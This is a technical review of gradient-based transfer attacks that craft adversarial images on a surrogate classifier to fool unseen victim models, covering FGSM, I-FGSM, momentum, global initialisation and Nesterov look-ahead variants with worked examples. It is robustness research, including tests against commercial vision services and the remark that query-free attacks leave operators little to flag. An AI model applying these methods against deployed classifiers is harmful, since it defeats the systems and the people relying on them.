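# Momentum, neighbourhood and flatness-based gradient updates for transferable adversarial examples

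## Transfer attacks and why more steps on one model can make them worse

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For an image classifier, the change is usually a noise pattern too faint for a person to notice. To compute the pattern, an attacker normally needs the model's gradients, which measure how its error responds to each pixel. But an example computed on one model often fools another that the attacker has never had access to. Researchers call this transfer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a contest held at the NIPS machine-learning conference, gives transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors.

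When an attack takes more gradient steps, it fools the model used to compute the gradients more reliably but often does worse on other models. Much of the research on transfer since 2017 has been an attempt to prevent this by changing how the attack uses those gradients.

### Surrogate, victim and budget

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on a surrogate model, with full access to its weights and gradients, and then submits the finished image to a victim model. The attacker sees neither the victim's gradients nor its outputs during the computation. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred such attacks, distinguishes them from black-box attacks that query the victim and use the scores or labels it returns.

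Robustness researchers measure transfer partly because keeping a model secret does not prevent it. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker who sends no trial queries gives the victim's operator little to flag. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested transfer outside the laboratory by sending adversarial images to Clarifai.com, a commercial labelling service whose model and training data they did not know. The service gave labels that the researchers judged irrelevant to the picture for 57% of the targeted images computed on VGG-16, a public network. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) also presents attacks as a way to evaluate a model's robustness before it is deployed.

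An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it output a class the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are far harder to transfer between models. When Liu and colleagues used a single surrogate, another model output the chosen class on at most 4% of images. Zhao and colleagues note that most work on transfer covers untargeted attacks.

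The perturbation budget ε caps how far any pixel value may move. Formally, the attacker keeps the L∞ norm of the change, meaning its largest absolute value over all pixels and colour channels, at or below ε. The usual budget is 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, about 6% of the range. The attack success rate is the share of a set $A$ of adversarial images that the victim $f$ misclassifies:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(A)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x_i^{adv}\in A}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i^{adv})\neq y_i\big)$$

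Here $y_i$ is the true class of image $i$, and the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when the model is wrong and 0 otherwise.

The settings have barely changed in nine years. Wang and colleagues use 1,000 images compatible with ImageNet, the standard photograph collection with 1,000 classes, at ε = 16, with ten updates of 1.6 each for untargeted attacks and 300 updates for targeted ones. Dong and colleagues also used 1,000 images, ε = 16 and ten updates, and kept only images that all their models classified correctly, so that any error on a perturbed image was caused by the attack.

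### From one step to ten

Let $x$ be the original image, $y$ its true class and $J$ the surrogate's loss. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the true class. The attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{x^{adv}} J(x^{adv},y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which dates from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), does this in one move by treating the loss as linear. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $x$, a small change δ raises the loss by about $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$. When no $\delta_i$ may exceed ε in size, the best choice moves every pixel the full distance ε in the direction of its own gradient's sign:

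$$x^{adv}=x+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

Real loss surfaces bend, and over a distance of 16 the linear estimate can go badly wrong. The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) takes a short step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats this $T$ times:

$$x_0^{adv}=x,\qquad x_{t+1}^{adv}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_t^{adv}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv},y)\big)\Big\}$$

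The clip operation pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. By convention α = ε/T, so ten steps of 1.6 add up to exactly 16 and this limit never comes into play. (Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the same procedure from a random starting point inside the budget.)

Take a pixel that starts at 120, and suppose that its gradient is negative at steps 4 and 7 and positive at the rest:

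| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | + | + | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + |
| Value after step | 121.6 | 123.2 | 124.8 | 123.2 | 124.8 | 126.4 | 124.8 | 126.4 | 128.0 | 129.6 |

I-FGSM leaves the pixel at 129.6, a change of 9.6 out of the 16 allowed. FGSM uses only the first sign and moves the pixel to 136 in one step. If all ten signs had agreed, I-FGSM would also have reached 136. So, apart from pixels at the ends of the brightness scale or with a gradient of exactly zero, the two final images differ only where the gradient changed sign between steps. I-FGSM always changes those pixels less than FGSM does.

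### The observation

Dong and colleagues computed adversarial examples on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and tested them on its successor, Inception-v4. I-FGSM succeeded on 100% of images on Inception-v3, compared with 72.3% for FGSM. On Inception-v4, FGSM did better, with 28.2% against 22.8% for I-FGSM. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on this difference is roughly two percentage points, so the gap is probably real, though not enormous. When they raised the number of steps from one to ten, I-FGSM's success on the other models gradually fell.

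In the same experiment, FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM in ten of the twelve ordered pairs of normally trained networks. The victim in both exceptions was Inception-v3, where I-FGSM led by 35.8% to 32.7% from Inception-v4 and by 37.8% to 32.6% from Inception-ResNet-v2. Wang and colleagues, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, found a much wider gap in FGSM's favour on VGG-16, 54.6% against 36.5%. The two methods tied at about 40% against an adversarially trained victim, one whose training data included adversarial examples.

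The size of the effect depends on which images are counted. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) had reported the effect a year before Dong and colleagues. Among images that had already fooled the Inception-v3 surrogate, 47% of the FGSM images and 33% of the iterative ones also fooled Inception-v4. Over all images, the error rates on Inception-v4 were 45% and 42%. FGSM fools the surrogate on fewer images, presumably the easier ones, which other models also misclassify more readily. Counting only images that fooled the surrogate therefore makes FGSM look better by comparison. The paper's most aggressive attack, which steps repeatedly towards the class that the surrogate rates least likely, fits the wider pattern under either count, since it fooled the surrogate on practically every image but produced an error rate of only 27% on Inception-v4.

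More steps can also improve transfer. *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes a surrogate trained specifically to yield transferable examples. On the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, its transfer rose clearly with the number of attack steps. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021), Xie, Wang and colleagues dropped the rule α = ε/T, kept the step size large and continued iterating after pixels reached the budget. This improved transfer for an attack that combines momentum with input transformations. The decline with more steps occurs with plain I-FGSM on ordinary surrogates, and even there it has exceptions.

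### What the standard diagnosis claims

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative methods may overfit to the parameters of a specific network, but said they had not studied this further. Dong and colleagues developed this into the explanation that most later papers repeat. In their account, FGSM "underfits" the surrogate because its linear assumption is crude, while I-FGSM takes greedy steps, ends up in "poor local maxima" and "overfits".

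The phrases "poor local maximum" and "overfitting" do not quite agree. A poor local maximum is a failure of search, which a better optimiser should fix. Overfitting is a failure of the objective. The search works, but a high loss on the surrogate poorly predicts the loss on the victim, so a better optimiser might make transfer worse. I-FGSM fools the surrogate nearly every time, so the maximum it reaches is poor only for attacking other models.

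The diagnosis holds only if the surrogate has regions of high loss that other models lack, and greedy ascent ends in them. The two conditions have different kinds of evidence.

Private regions plausibly exist, and *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) attributes them to flaws in the surrogate's decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted class changes. Dong and colleagues cite a plot by Liu and colleagues, who mapped five models' predictions on a flat slice of input space around a photograph of an anemone fish, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other. The models' boundaries lined up well, which helps to explain why transfer happens at all. Only VGG-16 had a small hole of wrong predictions inside the region it classified correctly, and an example in that hole would not transfer. This evidence is limited to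 one hole in one model, on one slice through one image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had found the opposite pattern, with adversarial examples filling contiguous stretches of the line that FGSM follows, "not in fine pockets". But that line covers very little of the input space, and I-FGSM leaves it as soon as the gradient's signs begin to change.

Near-identical networks provide better evidence that some weaknesses are specific to one model. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception-v3 twice, with different random initial weights and a different order of training examples. Their iterative attack caused 78% error on the copy used as the surrogate and 51% on the other. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports noticeably different transfer from two surrogates that shared an architecture and training data but had different random initial weights. Some of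 what an attack exploits is therefore specific to one set of weights, whatever its shape.

The main evidence that greedy ascent ends in such regions is the drop in transfer success with more steps. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran I-FGSM on a ResNet-18 surrogate with one to five steps. Two steps were enough for 100% success on the surrogate, but with four or more, the examples transferred worse than FGSM's. This is consistent with overfitting, but a success rate cannot show where an example lies on the loss surface. I-FGSM also cannot literally settle at a maximum, because the sign function discards the gradient's size. Each pixel moves by the full α however flat the surface is, so the image keeps moving around near a peak.

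Two other explanations fit the same curve. The first is the size of the perturbation. To explain why momentum helps, Dong and colleagues suggest that steadier directions produce a larger perturbation overall, which may aid transfer. The same reasoning would favour FGSM over I-FGSM, as the pixel example above shows. Liu and colleagues compared a 100-step attack with a one-step attack after tuning both to the same average distortion, about 23 units per pixel (root mean square). Averaged over the twenty pairs of different models, victims classified about 20% of images correctly after the 100-step attack and about 18% after the one-step attack, so the disadvantage of iterating nearly disappeared. This makes size a serious candidate, but the experiment used only 100 images, put no cap on individual pixels and followed the unsigned gradient, so it cannot settle how much of the gap at ε = 16 is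 due to size.

The other explanation, from Zhang and colleagues, is that later steps use gradients computed farther from the original image. Classifiers trained on the same photographs respond similarly to photographs but less similarly to inputs that no longer resemble them, so gradients computed close to the clean image should transfer best. They tested this by making the early steps longer and the late ones shorter. Transfer rose by just under three percentage points on average but stayed below that of FGSM. They attributed the shortfall to the tiny final steps, so their explanation remains possible but only partly supported.

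### The analogy with training

Dong and colleagues also proposed a way of thinking about the problem that has guided the field more than any measurement. Finding an adversarial example, they suggested, is like training a model, and transfer is like generalisation, the ability of a trained model to handle data it has not seen. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, spelled out the correspondence:

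| Training a classifier | Computing an adversarial example |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Pixel values of the example |
| Training data | Surrogate model |
| Test data | Victim models |
| Generalisation | Transfer |
| Better optimiser | Better update rule, such as momentum |
| More or augmented data | More surrogates, or altered copies of one |

Researchers designing attacks can try techniques from decades of work on generalisation, such as favouring flat regions of the loss.

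The analogy with training a classifier is loose in several places. With one surrogate, the "training set" has a single member. Nobody would expect a classifier fitted to one photograph to generalise, so under the analogy it is surprising that single-surrogate attacks transfer as well as they do. Adding surrogates does improve transfer. When Liu and colleagues computed examples on four models together, the held-out fifth model classified at most 6% of them correctly, and the examples needed less distortion than those from their single-model attacks.

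Generalisation theory also usually assumes that training and test data come from the same source, but surrogate and victim models are not sampled from a common source. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) accounts for this with an explicit term for the discrepancy between surrogate and victim models, which a more diverse set of surrogates reduces. An update rule applied to a single surrogate cannot add information about how the victim differs from it.

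Zhang and colleagues' point about distance complicates the comparison with ordinary training. Moving the example during an attack may itself change how far the surrogate and victim agree, whereas the choice of parameters in ordinary training does not change how closely the test data resemble the training data. Someone training a classifier can also stop when performance on held-out data begins to fall, but an attacker with a single surrogate has no held-out model to check against, which is one reason the field settled on a fixed ten steps.

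### Counting the cost

The compute these methods use is best measured in gradient evaluations, each of which is one forward and one backward pass through the surrogate for one image. FGSM needs one, and ten-step I-FGSM needs ten. Momentum adds none, because it only stores a running sum. A method that averages the gradients at 20 nearby points in each of ten steps needs 200.

Published comparisons often fix the number of steps but let the number of gradient evaluations vary. Zhao and colleagues found several attacks that computed gradients on many altered copies of the image per step and were reported to outperform attacks that used one. However, giving a baseline the same number of evaluations by adding steps may make it worse. In their tests, momentum-type attacks converged within ten steps and could then decline, while other kinds of attack were still improving. They recommend plotting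 transfer against the number of iterations for every method, which shows whether an attack was stopped too early or run too long.

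## Momentum as the accumulation of past gradients

I-FGSM uses each gradient for one step and then discards it, so a pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign moves back and forth and ends close to where it began. Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running total of all gradients so far, and each pixel moves in the direction of its total. B. T. Polyak proposed the technique in 1964 to speed up convergence in ordinary optimisation. Dong and colleagues brought it to adversarial attacks in 2017 as the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), which most later update rules build on.

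### The algorithm

The attacker chooses a perturbation budget ε, a number of steps $T$ and a decay factor μ, and sets the step size α = ε/T. The attack starts from the clean image, $x_0^{adv}=x$, with the accumulated gradient at zero, $g_0=0$. Each step has three parts.

1. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the current image and call it $d_t$.
2. Multiply the old total by μ and add the new gradient, divided by its L1 norm:

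$$g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{d_t}{\|d_t\|_1}$$

3. Move every pixel by α in the direction of the sign of its total:

$$x_{t+1}^{adv}=x_t^{adv}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The L1 norm is the sum of the gradient's absolute values over all pixels and colour channels. Dong and colleagues divide by it because the gradient's scale varies between iterations, and they note that any other norm would work.

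Cross-entropy shows where the variation comes from. The derivative of this loss with respect to the true class's score is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the true class. On a clean image with $p$ = 0.99 the derivative is −0.01, and once the attack has driven $p$ down to 0.01 it is −0.99. The gradient at the pixels tends to grow along with it. Without the division, the last few gradients would swamp the early ones, and the attack would behave much like I-FGSM. The division affects only how much one step counts against another. It leaves the signs and relative sizes within a single gradient alone. (Zhao and colleagues print the update without it, so anyone who implements their formula literally gets a different attack.)

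Writing $\hat g_i$ for the normalised gradient of step $i$ and unrolling the recursion gives

$$g_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mu^{\,t-i}\,\hat g_i .$$

With μ = 0, the method uses only the latest gradient, which makes it I-FGSM. With μ = 0.5, a gradient that is five steps old counts 1/32 as much as the newest. At the standard setting, μ = 1, the total is a plain sum of all the normalised gradients, so the "decay factor" causes no decay. When μ is above 1, the oldest gradients count most. With μ = 2, the first gradient has a weight of 512 by the tenth step, and the other nine together have 511. The attack then mostly repeats its first step, and it approaches FGSM as μ increases further.

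### What a running total does to one pixel

In the next two examples α is 1.6 and μ is 1. The gradients are one pixel's share of the normalised gradient, scaled up to readable numbers. (In a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, the average share is about four millionths.)

Suppose first that the gradient alternates between +3 and −1:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
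| Gradient | +3 | −1 | +3 | −1 | +3 | −1 | +3 | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| Running total | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Change, I-FGSM | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Change, MI-FGSM | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 14.4 | 16.0 |

I-FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient, so a gradient of −1 cancels one of +3 and the pixel ends where it started. MI-FGSM uses the sign of the accumulated gradient, which stays positive throughout in this example, so it uses the whole perturbation budget in the direction of the larger gradients.

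Now let the gradient be +3 for three steps and −1 for the remaining seven:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +3 | +3 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Running total | 3 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Change, I-FGSM | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0 | −1.6 | −3.2 | −4.8 | −6.4 |
| Change, MI-FGSM | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 14.4 | 16.0 |

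From the fourth step on, raising this pixel lowers the surrogate's loss. I-FGSM reverses direction and finishes at −6.4. MI-FGSM continues to +16, as before, because its running total filters out a real reversal as well as noise.

A smaller μ shortens the memory, so the update responds sooner to a reversal but filters out less fluctuation. With μ = 0.5, the alternating pixel still reaches +16, while the reversing pixel changes direction at the fifth step and ends at −3.2. But if the gradients alternate between +3 and −2, the total changes sign at every step with μ = 0.5 and the pixel ends at 0, whereas with μ = 1 it still reaches +16. Experiments are needed to determine which of these cases is common in real attacks.

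### Results on a single surrogate

Dong and colleagues tested MI-FGSM, with μ = 1, in the same experiment as FGSM and I-FGSM. From Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 it succeeded on 48.8% of images, more than twice I-FGSM's 22.8%, and it still fooled the surrogate every time. It led in all twelve ordered pairs of normally trained networks. Averaging their results by type of victim gives:

| Attack | Normally trained victims | Adversarially trained victims |
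|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.6% | 10.6% |
| I-FGSM | 24.2% | 7.0% |
| MI-FGSM | 52.4% | 17.0% |

Momentum roughly doubles I-FGSM's transfer in both columns, although five out of six attacks on adversarially trained networks still fail.

The gain from momentum does not depend on the sign function. In an appendix, Dong and colleagues limit the Euclidean (L2) length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, and use the gradient itself instead of its sign. Over the same twelve normally trained pairs, the one-step attack then averages 42.5% and the iterative attack 42.3%, so iterating no longer lowers the average much. Adding momentum to the iterative attack raises its average to 68.5%.

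To choose μ, they raised it from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Success on each of the three victims rose until about μ = 1 and then fell. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, repeated the sweep with a VGG-16 surrogate, 10,000 images and several momentum-based attacks, and found the best values at 1.0 or 1.2. So the setting carries over between quite different surrogates, unlike most settings in this literature.

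MI-FGSM won the non-targeted and targeted attack tracks of the 2017 NIPS competition. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the organisers ran every submitted attack against every submitted defence and ranked attacks by how often they fooled the defences. The final test used 5,000 images the organisers had kept secret. Independent teams built the defences, so the attackers could not pick weak ones, as researchers can when they test their own methods.

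The competition result does not show how much momentum contributed, because Dong and colleagues' non-targeted entry also attacked eight models at once, and using several surrogates helps a great deal by itself. The entry used ten steps and μ = 1. In their tests with three surrogates and Inception-v3 as the victim, the success rate was 72.1% for I-FGSM and 87.9% for MI-FGSM. Momentum therefore added about 16 percentage points, which is a useful gain but smaller than with a single surrogate.

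### Whether momentum preserves transfer in longer attacks

Dong and colleagues claim that momentum keeps examples transferable as the number of steps grows. With one step, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are both identical to FGSM, so both have a 28.2% success rate from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4. As the number of steps increased to ten, I-FGSM's success rate declined, while MI-FGSM's stayed high and was 48.8% at ten steps.

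So stopping I-FGSM early could not have matched momentum on Inception-v3, but on VGG-16 it closes most of the gap. With ten steps, Zhang, Yao and Wang measured an average success rate of 36.1% for I-FGSM and 55.6% for MI-FGSM. When they gave each attack its best settings, the rates were 51.6% and 56.7%. The gap shrank from almost 20 points to five, almost entirely because I-FGSM improved. Much of momentum's advantage on VGG-16 therefore comes from preventing the drop in success rate that I-FGSM suffers when it runs for too many steps. For a test against Google's commercial image-recognition service, Zhang, Yao and Wang cut I-FGSM to two steps.

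That protection runs out in longer attacks. The decline that Zhao and colleagues saw in longer momentum attacks was consistent across their four surrogates. It also appeared in tests with a vision transformer, which has a different architecture from the convolutional networks above, and with PubDef, a model trained specifically to withstand transfer attacks. Dong and colleagues tested only up to ten steps, the point where the decline can begin.

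The running total may explain why. With μ = 1, the tenth gradient is one of ten terms in the sum and the fiftieth is one of fifty, so each new gradient changes the direction of fewer pixels and the attack settles quickly. Later gradients still add up, though, so momentum only delays the response to them. If the reversing pixel above kept receiving gradients of −1, its total would reach zero at step 12 and turn negative at step 13, and from then on the pixel would move down. If later gradients reduce I-FGSM's transfer, a long enough run should reduce MI-FGSM's as well. Zhao and colleagues' curves are consistent with this explanation but do not rule out others.

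### Global momentum initialisation

MI-FGSM has no past gradients to accumulate at the first step, so it moves exactly as I-FGSM does. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, argue that this makes the early directions unreliable, a problem they call "gradient elimination". Their method, GI-FGSM, first runs five momentum steps at ten times the normal step size, then restores the clean image and keeps only the accumulated gradient. MI-FGSM then runs as usual, with this accumulated gradient as $g_0$. Each image needs 15 gradient evaluations instead of ten.

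With α = 1.6, each preliminary step is 16 units long, which is the entire budget. (The algorithm sets α = ε/T, but the paper's experimental settings give α as 1, which would make the preliminary steps 10 units long.) The first preliminary step produces the FGSM image, and after each later step a pixel is either at the edge of its permitted range or back in the middle. The total that GI-FGSM carries into the real attack therefore includes gradients from points as far from the clean image as the budget allows, which makes it similar to the methods that average gradients over a neighbourhood.

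GI-FGSM raised the success rate of Inception-v3 adversarial examples against Inception-v4 from 44.4% to 54.1%. Across all twelve pairs of normally trained networks in the same experiment, the average rose from 48.3% to 60.1%. Against adversarially trained victims, it rose only from 15.1% to 15.6%. Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the inherently low transferability of those models, which mostly restates the result. When they also transformed the input images at random during the attack, initialisation did help against these victims, raising success on one of them from 64.1% to 74.9%.

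Other groups have reproduced the gain, but at about half the size. On VGG-16, Zhang, Yao and Wang found a rise from 55.6% to 60.7%, but a look-ahead version of momentum did not benefit, falling from 57.4% to 56.9%. On ResNet-50, the 2026 review by Wang, Ge and colleagues reports averages of 38.3% for MI-FGSM and 44.7% for GI-FGSM over five defences and eight networks, including the surrogate itself.

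The extra evaluations do not explain the improvement. Momentum attacks gain little after ten steps, so five more ordinary steps would probably add little. Zhang, Yao and Wang also found that GI-FGSM did best with only five main steps, which brings its total back to ten evaluations.

They then replaced the single preliminary run with five runs from random starting points and averaged the totals. MI-FGSM's success rate on VGG-16 rose further, to 64.4%, and the look-ahead version now improved too. These gains suggest that the variety of points in the total helps more than having a total ready early. The five runs take five times as many preliminary gradient evaluations as one run of the same length.

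### Why momentum helps

Dong and colleagues offer several explanations for their result. Momentum may carry the image out of poor local maxima, it may steady the direction of the updates, or the steadier updates may add up to a larger perturbation. These explanations could all be true, but they lead to different predictions.

The size of the perturbation is the easiest to check. Zhao and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the finished images, a standard quality measure that can be converted to average distortion. Their values of 28.1 for PGD and 24.9 for MI-FGSM correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 10 and 14.6 units per pixel, out of the 16 allowed. Momentum therefore changes the image almost 50% more under the same nominal budget, and some of its advantage over I-FGSM could well come from this.

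Larger perturbations cannot be MI-FGSM's whole advantage, because FGSM moves practically every pixel by the full 16 units and still transfers far less well. In Dong and colleagues' tests, FGSM's transfer success averages 28.6%, against 52.4% for MI-FGSM. Good transfer doesn't need a large perturbation either. Zhao and colleagues also tested the diverse-inputs method, which resizes and pads the image at random before each gradient. Its perturbations were about as small as PGD's, yet it fooled the DenseNet-121 victim on 99.0% of images, against 85.7% for MI-FGSM and 79.6% for PGD. The comparison is not quite even, since the diverse-inputs attack ran for 50 steps with five image copies at each, and MI-FGSM ran for ten.

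By a rough estimate, perturbation size accounts for seven or eight of the 19 percentage points between I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. At ε = 16, I-FGSM succeeds on 16.2% of images against ResNet-152 and MI-FGSM on 35.6%. Dong and colleagues varied ε from 1 to 40 and found that success on this model grew linearly with ε for all three attacks. All their images were classified correctly to begin with, so the line for I-FGSM should start near zero. Enlarging its perturbation by the ratio of 14.6 to 10 would therefore raise its success rate to about 24%. The ratio comes from another laboratory and another surrogate, so the estimate could easily be off by several points, but it would have to be badly wrong for size to explain the whole gap.

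For steadier directions, Dong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of successive updates, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM throughout the attack. This shows less than it seems to, because two successive totals share all but one of their terms and would look similar whatever the gradients were. If the normalised gradients were all equally long and at right angles to one another, the totals after $s$ and $t$ steps, with $s<t$, would have a cosine similarity of

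$$\cos(g_s,g_t)=\sqrt{s/t}.$$

Successive totals would start at 0.71 and reach 0.95 by the tenth step even though the gradients had nothing in common.

Real gradients are close to this case. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that the raw gradients of different steps had a cosine similarity of almost zero. Their evidence for gradient elimination is that the cosine similarity between the totals at steps 1 and 3 is nearly 0.3 lower than between those at steps 8 and 10. The formula gives 0.58 and 0.89, a difference of 0.32. With five gradients in the total beforehand, as in GI-FGSM, the formula gives a difference of 0.06, and they report less than 0.1. Their measurements are therefore about what summing unrelated vectors would produce. Their theoretical argument does not supply the missing evidence, since it shows only that consistent gradients raise the surrogate's loss and does not involve the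 victim.

The accumulated total is better understood as an average, which brings out whatever the gradients share, than as a way to steady the update direction. Steadiness is the wrong quantity to focus on because no attack has a steadier direction than FGSM, which never changes it. If any two gradients have a cosine similarity of only 0.05, a single gradient has a similarity of 0.22 with their common component, and the sum of ten has a similarity of 0.59.

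The sweep of μ supports this explanation. When μ is 0, the latest gradient determines each step, and when μ is 2, the first gradient mostly does. Transfer peaks near 1, where all the gradients count equally. If size or steadiness mattered most, transfer would have kept rising as μ approached 2, the end of the range closest to FGSM. The sweep doesn't prove that the component the gradients share is the part that also fools other models, but that would explain the peak.

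Momentum does more than average gradients, since I-FGSM's final perturbation is already a sum of ten gradient signs. MI-FGSM adds the gradients before taking the sign, so large gradients outweigh small ones. It also favours early gradients, because the gradient at the clean image enters all ten totals while the last gradient enters only one. If gradients near the clean image are crucial to transfer, as Zhang, Yao and Wang suggest, this early weighting would also help.

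The explanation that momentum helps an attack escape poor maxima has the weakest support. Dong and colleagues infer it from ordinary optimisation, where momentum can carry a search over small humps, and from the holes Liu and colleagues plotted in VGG-16's decision regions. They did not show that I-FGSM's examples lie in such holes or that MI-FGSM's do not. Momentum should also carry an image past good maxima as readily as poor ones, and the decline in Zhao and colleagues' longer runs is hard to reconcile with a method that reliably escapes bad regions.

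A simple experiment would separate the three explanations. One could run MI-FGSM to the end, keep only the final total $g_T$, and apply it to the clean image in a single jump, $x+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_T)$. The perturbation is then as large as FGSM's, and there are no intermediate steps through which the image could escape local maxima. If the jump transfers as well as MI-FGSM, the averaged direction is enough. If it does no better than FGSM, the path matters. One could also take I-FGSM's final image and push every pixel the full 16 units in the direction it had already moved, which would show how much of I-FGSM's deficit is due to its smaller perturbation.

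Wang, Chen and colleagues came close to running the first of these tests in an experiment on video classifiers. They set $T$ = 1, so GI-FGSM took its preliminary steps, returned to the clean video and made one full-budget jump, the same size as FGSM's. They report that initialisation improved transfer by more than 15% on average across their video experiments, but the results varied between surrogates. With a non-local network built on ResNet-101, success on the surrogate itself rose from 77.2% to 100%, but the average over the other five models rose only from 40.8% to 42.0%, and two of the five became harder to fool. An averaged direction can thus make the attack on the surrogate much stronger without increasing its size, but the benefit to transfer varies considerably between models.

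## Look-ahead gradients and how far ahead to look

With momentum, the running total of past gradients determines most of an attack's next step before the next gradient is computed. Yurii Nesterov's 1983 method takes advantage of this by computing the gradient at the point where the stored momentum would carry it, then using that gradient to correct the step. Lin and colleagues adapted the idea to transfer attacks in 2019, and several later attacks differ from theirs mainly in where they compute the extra gradients.

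### Nesterov's correction on a simple loss

Ordinary momentum climbs a loss $J$ by keeping a velocity $v$ and updating the position $x$:

$$v_{t+1}=\mu v_t+\nabla J(x_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha v_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\mu v_t+\alpha\nabla J(x_t)$$

The term $\alpha\mu v_t$ does not depend on the new gradient. Nesterov's version therefore makes that part of the move first and computes the gradient at the point it reaches:

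$$v_{t+1}=\mu v_t+\nabla J(x_t+\alpha\mu v_t)$$

Take the loss $J(x)=-\tfrac12(x-10)^2$, which peaks at 10 and has gradient $10-x$. Both methods start at 0 with α = μ = 0.5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain momentum, position after step | 5.00 | 10.00 | 12.50 | 12.50 | 11.25 | 10.00 |
| Nesterov, look-ahead point | 0.00 | 7.50 | 10.63 | 11.09 | 10.66 | 10.22 |
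| Nesterov, position after step | 5.00 | 8.75 | 10.31 | 10.55 | 10.33 | 10.11 |

After two steps, plain momentum is exactly on the peak, where the gradient is zero, but its stored velocity carries it on to 12.5. Nesterov's method is at 8.75 after two steps, where the gradient still points towards the peak. However, it uses the gradient at its look-ahead point, 10.63, which is already past the peak. That gradient points back and slows the move, so Nesterov's method overshoots by 0.55, compared with 2.5 for plain momentum.

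On any parabola the correction has a simple form. If the curvature is $h$ (1 in the example), the look-ahead gradient equals $\nabla J(x_t)-\alpha\mu h v_t$, and so

$$v_{t+1}=\mu(1-\alpha h)\,v_t+\nabla J(x_t).$$

This is plain momentum with a smaller decay factor, 0.25 instead of 0.5 in the example. With many variables, the reduction is largest in the directions where the loss curves most. Old gradients therefore decay quickly in those directions and slowly in the others, whereas plain momentum with a single μ decays them at the same rate in every direction.

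### NI-FGSM

The Nesterov iterative fast gradient sign method (NI-FGSM) replaces the velocity with MI-FGSM's accumulated gradient and the final move with a sign step:

$$x_t^{nes}=x_t^{adv}+\alpha\mu g_t$$

$$g_{t+1}=\mu g_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{nes},y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^{nes},y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}^{adv}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t^{adv}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

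NI-FGSM computes one gradient per step, so it takes as much computation as MI-FGSM. Lin and colleagues generated adversarial examples on Inception-v3 with 4 to 16 steps and found that NI-FGSM's transferred better than MI-FGSM's at every number of steps. They concluded that looking ahead improves transfer and speeds up the attack.

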